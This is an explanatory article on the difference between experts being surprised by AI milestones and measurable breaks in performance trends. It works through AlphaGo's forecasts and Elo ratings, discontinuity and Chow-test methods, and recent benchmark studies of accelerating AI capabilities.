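# Expert surprise and measured trend breaks in past AI milestones

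## What is the difference between a surprised expert and a broken trend?

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none at the board game Go. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Many experts were surprised, and Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the win over Fan Hui as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Whether AlphaGo also broke the trend in Go programs' progress is still open to dispute. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, wrote that the answer "isn't obvious" after accounting for the computing power, data and effort behind the program.

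Saying that a result surprised experts and saying that it broke a trend are separate claims, though people often conflate them. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". "Unexpected" describes what people had believed, but whether the leap was "unprecedented" can be checked only against the record of earlier programs.

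### The basic terms

An expert surprise is an outcome that informed people had forecast as improbable or much further away. Unless they stated their forecast beforehand, we have only their memory of being surprised and cannot work out how wrong they were. The outcome is usually a milestone, a named achievement, such as beating a champion, that a system either reaches or does not.

A metric is a number that tracks performance over time. The usual metric in games is the Elo rating, which measures playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of games each will win. On the scale Silver and colleagues used, a player rated 230 points higher than an opponent has a 79% chance of winning. The usual metric in recognition tasks is the error rate, the share of answers a system gets wrong. Many other metrics are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in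 a fixed way, which lets researchers compare systems from different years.

A trend is a line or curve that fits a metric's past record values and can be extended to predict the next ones. Suppose the best programs for a board game have gained 50 Elo points a year for a decade. At the end of 2020, they are rated 2,000 and the human champion is rated 2,500. The trend predicts that the programs will reach 2,050 at the end of 2021 and the champion's 2,500 at the end of 2030.

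A trend break occurs when the metric clearly departs from that line, and it can take two forms. One is a jump, a single step far above the predicted value. For example, a program rated 2,550 at the end of 2021 would be 500 points above the line. Gaining 500 points would have taken ten years at the old rate, so the program would be ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 technological trends by an AI forecasting research group, calls such a step a discontinuity and also gives its size in years ahead of trend.

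A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. Suppose the programs start to gain 150 points a year instead of 50. At the end of 2021 they are at 2,150, only two years ahead of trend, which few people would notice. But they reach the champion's level in early 2024, more than six years earlier than on the old trend.

Health researchers make the same distinction when they ask whether a policy such as a smoking ban changed hospital admissions. They extend the earlier trend past the date of the ban and compare the later figures with it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* is a tutorial on this method. The regression model in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* has separate terms for a change in level and a change in slope, and an analyst can leave out either one.

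A jump is visible in one data point, while a change of slope takes several. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally requires two fast steps in a row before counting a new rate of growth. Noisy data lengthen the wait. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a sudden speedup in the growth of AI capabilities and measured how long it took to detect the change from benchmark scores. When the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long on average. A change of slope can therefore be well under way before anyone can demonstrate it.

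*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, reports a recent trend break in this sense. One of its measures, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14.0 months before a break in December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The researchers ran the same test, which did not depend on anyone's expectations, on a second measure, the performance multiplier. They found no significant break and kept a single trend line for it.

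Progress can be fast without breaking its trend. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones, yet each paper improved only a little on the last and no project leapt ahead of the others. Someone who ignored the field for those four years would have been astonished by the change, even though the papers published along the way showed steep but fairly regular progress.

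Two further terms help avoid mistaking an ordinary result for a broken trend. A break is robust if the past trend was regular enough that the new value lies outside any plausible continuation of it. If the earlier points are few or scattered, many lines fit them about equally well, so a new point above the best-fitting line is weak evidence of a break. An input-adjusted trend is one corrected for changes in computing power, data and effort. If the program rated 2,550 ran on a hundred times as much hardware as its predecessors, the raw ratings show a jump, but the corrected ones may show a small jump or none.

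### Beliefs and data points

An expert is surprised when an event conflicts with her beliefs, while a trend breaks when a data point departs from earlier ones. The same event can therefore surprise one expert but not another, and break the trend in one metric but not another. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons came about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but it found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, based on evidence it calls weak.

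A milestone by itself cannot show a break in a trend, because it has no earlier values to depart from. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of scooters of that brand went from zero to one, which on a strict reading is infinitely many years of progress in a day, but the total number of scooters hardly changed. "First program to beat a champion" has the same problem, so we have to look at the programs' ratings over time to find out whether the trend broke.

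A robust trend break ought to surprise anybody who predicts by extending lines, but Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, separates the question of how progress went from the question of how well we would have predicted it, and gives a case in which the answers differ. When aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, it was unclear whether steamship speeds had been growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the growth was linear, and at that rate steamships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster of the time who assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by much less. Korzekwa prefers to start from description, partly because it does not require guessing what a hypothetical forecaster would have thought.

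### The four combinations

Expert surprise and a broken trend can each happen without the other, so there are four possibilities. Each row of the table gives a different history of the invented board game. In every row, the programs are at 2,000 points at the end of 2020, the past trend is 50 points a year and the champion is at 2,500.

| Combination | Experts' forecast, made in 2020, for a program to match the champion | What then happens | Error of the forecast | Distance from trend |
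|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and break | 2030 | A program rated 2,550 appears at the end of 2021 | 9 years | 10 years ahead |
| Surprise only | 2045 | Programs gain 50 points a year and reach 2,500 at the end of 2030 | 15 years | None |
| Break only | 2021 | A program rated 2,550 appears at the end of 2021 | None | 10 years ahead |
| Neither | 2030 | Programs gain 50 points a year and reach 2,500 at the end of 2030 | None | None |

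Experts who forecast only by extending the trend line are surprised exactly when the trend breaks. Experts who rely on something else can be surprised without a break, or can expect a break before it happens. In the history with a surprise and no break, the experts may have believed that the game requires an intuition that computers lack, and never looked at the ratings. In the history with a break and no surprise, they may have known that a rich company had put a large team and a lot of hardware on the problem and was nearly finished, which the trend line did not reflect.

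The largest forecasting error in the table is in the history where progress was perfectly regular. We can therefore infer little from the size of an expert's error about how large a break was, or even whether there was one.

### From hand-built to learned methods

People tend to look for trend breaks when the way of building systems changes, and in AI the most relevant change is the shift from hand-built to learned methods. In a hand-built system, programmers write the rules and choose the features, which are the properties of the input that the program uses. A hand-built chess program might count nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, subtract points for an exposed king, and search ahead for the move that leads to the best total. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer told Scientific American that a small amount of such knowledge is enough for a strong chess program but not for a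 strong Go program. Go depends largely on patterns that strong players recognise but cannot easily write down as rules.

A learned system gets its judgments from data. It is usually built around a neural network, a program with many layers of simple numerical units and adjustable connections between them. Training changes the strength of the connections little by little until the outputs fit the examples. The examples can come from people or from self-play, in which the system plays against itself and reinforces whatever led to wins. The first AlphaGo used both. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), it studied 30 million moves by human experts and then improved by playing itself over several months of computer time. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and overtook it after three days and five million games of self-play.

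The shift is seldom clean. Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo kept some hand-crafted features in the part that searches ahead, and the strongest Go programs before it already had components that had learned to predict human moves.

There is good reason to expect a trend to break when a learned system replaces a hand-built one. A hand-built system improves as fast as its programmers can think of new rules, and the past trend largely reflects that pace. A learned system improves with data and computing power, which a laboratory can multiply within months, so its progress need not follow the old trend.

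Some people go further and expect very large jumps. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes AlphaGo Zero as a sign that a simple system from a single laboratory can quickly pull far ahead of everyone else ("foom" is slang for an explosive gain in capability). A related argument holds that intelligence may rest on something like one algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress in one step. AI Impacts finds this argument weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity alone cannot make one likely.

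A new method can also win without producing a jump. Suppose that learned programs for the invented game begin at 1,500 at the end of 2018, well below the hand-built ones, and gain 200 points a year. At the end of 2021 they reach 2,100 and take the record from the hand-built programs, which stand at 2,050. This puts the record one year ahead of trend, which is hardly a jump, but it then climbs four times as fast as before. People who followed only the record would see its slope change, which they could have predicted by following the learned programs from the start.

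### Why the distinction matters

People often cite the claim that experts were wrong by ten years as evidence that AI progress jumps. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) made this claim about Go in the week of the announcement, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still placed AlphaGo's victory "a decade before many experts thought possible". They may well be right about the experts, but it doesn't follow that AlphaGo came ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go unless the experts had based their dates on that trend.

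If AI progress comes in large jumps, one developer could get far ahead of the others with little warning to anyone else. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that dealing with faults in AI systems as they appear is much more workable when each system is only slightly better than the last. If experts are instead just bad at predicting when milestones will arrive, the sensible response is to give their dates less weight and watch the metrics.

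The distinction has also begun to appear in proposals for safety rules. AI companies have published thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. The procedure is to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend and then determine whether a new model breaks it. In the invented game, the 2021 program would trigger such a rule even in the history where every expert had expected it, but the champion's defeat in 2030 would not, however much it shocked the experts who had predicted 2045.

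## How is a trend break measured?

A rule that reacts to trend breaks, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, needs a way to find them, and jumps and changes of slope require different methods. To measure a jump, researchers compare one new value with the value that the past rate predicts. To find a change of slope, they test whether two lines fit a series of values so much better than one line that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

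### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts first chooses a metric and collects its past record values. Most inventions affect several metrics. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from their seeds, possible metrics include the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton and the number of injured workers.

The researchers then work out the past rate of progress. They treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. They calculate the average rate between the first and last values of what they regard as the current trend, rather than fitting a line to all the points. The result therefore depends heavily on those two values. If the first system in the series was unusually weak, past progress looks faster and any later jump looks smaller.

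Finally, they convert the new value into years. In AI Impacts' own example, a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The step is 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since only five years have passed, the new value is 95 years ahead of trend. As a formula:

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

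The calculation for an exponential trend is the same, but it uses logarithms of the values. Growth of a third of one per cent a year also adds 2 units a year at a level of 600. On that trend, a value of 800 would be about 81 years ahead.

Because the calculation starts from the last recorded value, catching up to the earlier trend does not count as a jump. If a metric stays flat for a century and then improves by a century's worth of progress in one step, the formula gives zero.

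AI Impacts reports jumps that put a metric at least ten years ahead of its trend, and calls those of at least a hundred years large. Counting in years makes it possible to compare jumps in technologies as different as ships and cotton gins, but it makes the threshold much harder to reach for a metric that grows quickly. A value ten years ahead of trend is about 10% above the prediction if the metric grows by 1% a year, but about a thousand times the prediction if the metric doubles every year. Many AI metrics grow quickly, so an AI system can do something remarkable and still be far less than ten years ahead of trend.

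The last step is to decide whether the break is robust. There is no formula for this, and in *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes it as a matter of her own judgment. The tallest human structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. Grace counts this as a robust break. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, was also calculated to be more than a century ahead of the trend, but she does not count it as robust because after Djoser it was unclear which trend to extend. This judgment matters because only 20 of the 88 jumps that AI Impacts found passed the test, and another researcher might judge differently.

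### Testing for a change of slope

The usual test for a change of slope is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. An analyst fits one line to all the data, then fits two separate lines, one to the points before a chosen date and one to the points after it. For each version she squares the gaps between the points and the lines and adds them up. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow the points, so the test has to show that the improvement is larger than this extra freedom would produce by chance. It uses the F-statistic, which the econometrician Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out in this form:

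F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of squared gaps between the data and the single line, S₂ is the same sum for the two lines, and n is the number of data points. For straight lines, the number of extra parameters, k, is 2 because the level and the slope can both change. The total number of parameters, m, is 4 because each of the two lines has a level and a slope. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. When the trend hasn't changed, F tends to be near 1.

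This form of the test requires a date chosen in advance, such as the outbreak of a war. AI seldom has an obvious date, so researchers run the test at every possible date and place the break where F is largest.

*TasteVal* used such a scan to find the break in its compute multiplier, which is the computing power that the best human attempt needs to reach a given score, divided by what the AI model needs. The researchers evaluated 20 models and fitted the trend to the 17 that were at the frontier on release. With the multipliers on a logarithmic scale, they tried every release date that left at least three models on each side as the break point. F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

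The published fits allow a rough check of the 26.5 figure. A single line explains 82% of the variation in the multipliers and two lines explain 96%, so the unexplained share falls from 0.18 to 0.04. With 17 models, the formula gives (0.14 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.04 ÷ 13), or about 23. Rounding in the two percentages is enough to explain the difference.

The two lines can differ by a change of slope or a jump, and either can produce a large F. GPT-5.2 did score well above the model before it, Claude Opus 4.5, with a multiplier of 0.28 against 0.12. To separate the two effects, *TasteVal* also fitted a single line that can bend at the break but cannot jump. The median estimate of the doubling time after the break barely changed, from 2.7 months with separate lines to 2.5 months, so the faster growth does not depend on the jump at GPT-5.2.

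The step itself, from 0.12 to 0.28, would not count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, because it equals about 17 months of progress at the earlier rate, far short of the required ten years. The other procedure detects a clear break in the same data.

### Why searching for the date inflates significance

Statisticians judge a result such as F = 26.5 by its p-value, the probability of getting a value at least that large when there is no break. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. The standard tables apply only when the analyst tests one date. A scan tests many dates and keeps the largest F, so it is more likely to find a large value by chance.

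The 17 models can be split in twelve places with at least three on each side. If the twelve tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The true figure is lower, because neighbouring splits share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%. A fair test compares the largest F with the largest F that the same search would find in data without a break.

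The thresholds are much higher when the break date is found by searching. Hansen searched about fifty years of quarterly US economic growth for a break, using a close relative of F and a model with seven parameters that could change. The threshold for significance at the 1% level would be about 18.5 for a date fixed in advance, but it is 26.72 after a search. His result was 27, which gives a p-value of 0.008. That p-value was too low, because the higher thresholds assume a very long series. When Hansen simulated many series without a break and searched each in the same way, the p-value rose to 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

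*TasteVal* also simulated 3,000 series with no break by resampling the scatter around the single line, then scanned each one for a break. Fewer than one in a thousand had a peak as high as the one in the real data, so the search alone cannot explain the break in the compute multiplier.

Their second measure, the performance multiplier, compares a model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how much computing power the model used. Its F-statistic also peaked at GPT-5.2, at 7.2. If the researchers had chosen that date in advance, the standard table would have given a p-value of about 0.008, and most people would have called it a break. After the researchers corrected for searching across dates, the p-value was 0.12.

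A scan can also show that a trend broke without showing exactly when. To test how certain the date was, the researchers resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and repeated the scan on each sample. The break fell on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples, on GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and on other nearby releases in most of the rest. The rate before the break is even less certain, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2. The multiplier was estimated to double every 14 months before the break, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6 to 54 months. This does not overlap with the interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months after the break, so the evidence for an acceleration is good, but the size of the acceleration could be anything from modest to enormous.

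Trend breaks are hardest to judge in the newest data. Hansen recommends not searching for breaks in the first and last 15% of a series, because estimates based on a handful of points are misleading. He also notes that the test has little power near the end of the series, where forecasters need it most. Because of its three-model minimum, *TasteVal* could not detect a break at either of the two latest releases. In economics, *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* similarly reports that conclusions about a productivity slowdown since 1990 varied considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised old figures and new ones came in.

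### How soon can researchers detect an acceleration?

It is hard to tell how well a detection method works on real data, because nobody knows for certain whether the trend broke. The simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore uses invented data. The paper mainly contributes a way to place AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the model's score on the benchmark along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

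The researchers tested the detection method on simulated data in which capability grows steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. A typical simulation has 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers add random noise and discard scores close to 0% or 100%. The method uses only the remaining scores to reconstruct the models' capabilities. It then fits a line with one bend to the frontier models and estimates where the bend is. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by a set ratio.

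It detected the doubled rate about three months after the change. Speedups of four or eight times made little difference to the delay. The share of models that accelerated mattered more, with detection 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The researchers then ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This makes the three-month figure much less impressive. If a real acceleration occurred in one of every five periods and the method detected every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. The researchers recommend the method only as a monitoring tool that flags possible accelerations for further investigation. Unlike the scan in *TasteVal*, it has no step that compares the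 result with what a search would find in data without a break.

The test also assumes that capability is a single number, that the acceleration is sudden, and that the noise follows a normal distribution. When the researchers checked the last assumption against real scores, one statistical test found no departure from a normal distribution, but three others did. A gradual acceleration, or one confined to a few skills, would probably take longer to detect.

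### The scale and the baseline

Choices made before any test is run, about what to plot and how far back to start, can create or remove a break. Suppose a recognition system's error rate falls from 40% to 30% to 20% in successive years, and then to 10%. The table applies AI Impacts' formula to the last step on three scales.

| Scale | Earlier progress | Last step | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
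| Error rate | 10 percentage points a year | 10 percentage points | 0 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | Errors halve in two years | Errors halve in one year | 1 |
| Reciprocal (answers per error) | 1.25 more a year | 5 more, from 5 to 10 | 3 |

Which of the three scales is suitable depends on the purpose. The raw error rate is suitable if each error does equal harm, and the reciprocal if what matters is how long a system runs before it fails. The safest finding is one that holds on all three. AI Impacts checked all three for AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, and found no jump of ten years on any of them.

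The measured size of a trend break also depends on the length of the baseline. When AI Impacts treated all land speed records as one linear trend, it found no jump of more than ten years. When it divided the same records into several shorter trends, it found four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year if the data begin in 2023, and by 0.42 if they include sparser earlier results. A model one unit above the last record would represent 1.8 years of progress on the short baseline and 2.4 years on the long one.

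A short baseline reflects the current rate of progress better but rests on fewer points. A long one is steadier but may mix periods in which progress had different causes. Analysts who choose the baseline's start date after seeing the result can often get the answer they prefer.

### The shape of the curve

The choice of curve can matter more than either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. For tonnage, an old measure of carrying capacity, the researchers extended a straight line up to 1804 and an exponential curve afterwards, and found eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years. For displacement, the ship's weight, they found six.

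They then tried a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical at a specific date. It fits these ships fairly well, because one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a nearly straight line. With this curve, neither measure has a jump of more than ten years.

The civilian steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend in warship tonnage but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Its tonnage was about 23,000, while the largest warship of the following year had about 4,100. AI Impacts compared it with warships because there is no long record of the largest ships of all kinds. This seems reasonable, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the warships.

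The hyperbola becomes vertical in about 1869, so it predicts a ship of any size by then. A ship launched in 1858 therefore cannot be more than 11 years early, however large it is. For the same reason, ten-year jumps were impossible in the 1860s, so their absence is no evidence of smooth progress. Their absence in earlier decades is some evidence, because such jumps were still possible then.

The hyperbola was also a bad forecast. It implied infinitely large ships in 1869, but nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. AI Impacts thinks warship growth may really have been closer to hyperbolic for a time, but cannot explain why. Choosing a curve afterwards to fit the data can make almost any break disappear, so a break should be dismissed this way only if there is another reason to expect that curve.

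### Narrow metrics and ceilings

A narrow metric is more likely to contain a jump than a broad one. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was about two thousand years ahead of trend in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the telegraph was no improvement for messages that long.

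Some narrow metrics have an unstated requirement that a technology must meet before its progress counts. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did so in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of gains in speed all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. A plot of the speed and range of aeroplanes would have shown fairly steady progress. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct solutions can produce the same effect, because a model may improve at every step of a task for years before it completes the whole task.

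Broad metrics have the opposite fault, in that they can hide a large jump on a single benchmark. In a simple average of 38 benchmarks, a 38-percentage-point jump on one raises the average by only one point.

Most benchmarks also have a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%, which distort the trend between them. If a model's capability grows by the same amount each year and its score follows the S-shaped curve from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, its yearly scores might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The yearly gain rises from 10 points to 38 and then falls back to 10, so progress appears to accelerate and then stall even though capability grew steadily. Errors in the answer key make the stall come even earlier. The paper places many benchmarks on one scale, so progress can be followed after the easier tests have reached their limits, provided that enough models have taken both the old tests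 and the new ones.

### Adjusting for inputs

A clear break in performance doesn't show whether the new system used a better idea or was just bigger. *Discontinuous Progress*, by Nuño Sempere, quotes AI Impacts asking whether recent Go programs were a jump in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware".

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how to adjust a whole trend for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The researchers assume that

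capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more computing power and b stands for everything else, such as better algorithms and data. They estimate k from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, because within such a family only the computing power should matter. They then subtract the effect of computing power from each frontier model's capability and follow b over time. It rises by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the unadjusted 0.55.

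Their average estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times the computing power adds about 0.39 units. If a new model stands 0.4 units above the unadjusted trend but used ten times as much computing power as the trend would suggest, the adjustment removes almost all of the jump. However, the estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 among them. With the lowest value, about a third of the jump remains, and with the highest, the model falls slightly below the adjusted trend. Because of the same uncertainty, the yearly rise in b could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

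Data and effort are harder to correct for, since there is no agreed way to convert a year of a researcher's work into units of capability. Yet effort can be the main change. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about 23 billion dollars at 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The break would therefore look smaller if measured per dollar of research than per kilogram of explosive.

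An adjustment may also account for one input and miss another. *TasteVal* gives every model the same computing budget for experiments but does not limit how much text the model generates while reasoning about them. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. That difference equals about three and a half months of progress at the rate since December 2025, or about 16 months at the rate before then. If newer models think for longer at their highest settings, some of the measured acceleration comes from this extra computing power rather than from better judgment per unit of thought.

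Whether to adjust a trend for spending depends on the question. A government that wants to know what AI systems will be able to do next year needs the unadjusted trend, because capabilities gained through higher spending count too. Judging whether a new method was a breakthrough requires the adjusted trend.

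## Was AlphaGo a surprise, a trend break or both?

To find out whether AlphaGo surprised experts, we need forecasts they made before it beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The best known comes from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial Go programs of the time. For *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a Wired article, Alan Levinovitz asked him after a match when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "I think maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Ten years would have meant 2024, so AlphaGo's win came about eight and a half years earlier than he estimated.

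The forecast became firmer as others repeated it. Big Think's summary of the Wired article said experts predicted at least ten more years of human dominance. By January 2016, Scientific American reported that "many" had predicted at least another ten years.

Silver and colleagues cite three works for their statement that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. One is Levinovitz's Wired article, and the others date from 2000 and 2002. A 2002 prediction that such a win was at least ten years away would have been correct, because it took thirteen. Only the Wired article can support the claim that experts were wrong by a decade, and it contains one programmer's hedged guess and Levinovitz's view that even ten years might be too optimistic.

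### Other forecasts on record

Several people had expected the milestone much sooner than Coulom. Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and projected that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

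According to *The Mystery of Go*, Feng-Hsiung Hsu made much the same ten-year forecast in 2007 as Coulom did in 2014. Hsu was the chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. His forecast pointed to 2017, which was nearly right, but he was wrong about the method. He favoured the search methods of chess programs and doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, would play a significant role. AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo search.

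Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had worked on Fuego, a leading open-source Go program, were more cautious. In *Go-bot, go* (2014), they wrote only that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grand masters.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Implied date | Error for Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | About ten years | 2017 | About 1 year too late |
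| Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | Eventually | None | No date to compare |
| Bowling | 2015 | At most five years | 2020 or earlier | None |

Coulom predicted a win without a handicap, while Yamashita and Bowling predicted superhuman play. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Measured against that date, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and Coulom's seven years too late. The choice of event shifts each error by a year or so, but Coulom is still the only one of the five forecasters who was badly wrong.

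These five forecasts are not a random sample of expert opinion, since journalists and bloggers tend to preserve striking predictions. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of computer Go. He also mentions a meeting of game AI specialists, about a year before AlphaGo, at which people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. So some specialists expected progress to depend partly on how much effort went into it. Coulom gave no such condition, and he may have assumed that only small teams would keep working on Go.

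The clearest evidence of surprise comes from after AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. In January 2016, when the result was public, David Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer both told Scientific American that Lee Sedol would beat AlphaGo in March. Both had written Go programs and knew how strong AlphaGo had been in October. AlphaGo won the March match four games to one.

Brundage got this match right by extrapolating from the ratings DeepMind had published for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. He projected them to about five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level, before counting any improvement in the program itself. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

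### The trend before AlphaGo

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan or higher. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are much closer together in strength. A weaker player can place extra stones on the board at the start, and one stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank, so players also measure differences in strength in stones.

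The longest record of Go programs is a graph that Katja Grace compiled in 2013. In a September 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano cited her study as evidence that programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A 2013 study cannot cover the last two years of that period. Grace also reports Fotland's warning that the older figures are poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

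Progress was also uneven. Schaeffer and colleagues describe dramatic and rapid improvement after about 2005, when researchers began to use Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays many random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win. It runs more simulations of the moves that do well, then plays the move with the most wins. Programmers therefore don't have to write rules for judging a Go position. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional in a game where it received a four-stone handicap, but progress had been slower for a few years.

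Ranks on KGS, an online server where people and programs play Go, give a rough measure of the slowdown. Christiano puts the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan, and Silver and colleagues list Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan in 2015. Programs gained one or two ranks in those three years; at the old pace, they would have gained three.

DeepMind and other groups then began using neural networks. Brundage describes two other programs that improved quickly in the months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because of neural networks. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two researchers, gained two or three ranks within months and settled at 5 dan.

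Brundage takes these gains as a sign that computer Go was already speeding up, but they barely raised the record. At 5 dan, darkforest was still a rank below the older Crazy Stone and Zen, so its rapid rise was only catching up. Zen's rise from 6 to 7 dan did set a record, but it equalled only about one year of progress at the old rate of one stone a year. At that rate, programs would have risen from their 2012 level to about 8 dan by then, so the best programs other than AlphaGo were slightly behind the long-run trend just before AlphaGo became public.

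### AlphaGo's ratings

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes moves to explore, and a value network estimates who will win from a position. Silver and colleagues measured the effect in a tournament with five other programs and five seconds per move. They fixed the Elo scale by giving Fan Hui his existing rating of 2,908. GnuGo, which used methods that predate Monte Carlo tree search, rated 431. Fuego rated 1,148, Pachi 1,298, Zen 1,888 and Crazy Stone 1,929.

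*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) gives the ratings of the later versions. In the paper, AlphaGo Fan is the version that beat Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee is the one that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won all 60 online games it played against top professionals in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games.

The table shows how far each version was ahead of trend, counting from Crazy Stone's 1,929 points at the start of 2015. It doesn't correct for hardware or anything else. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

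| Version | Hardware during play | Elo | Years ahead at 230 points a year | At 200 | At 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 GPUs, many machines | 3,144 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3,739 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
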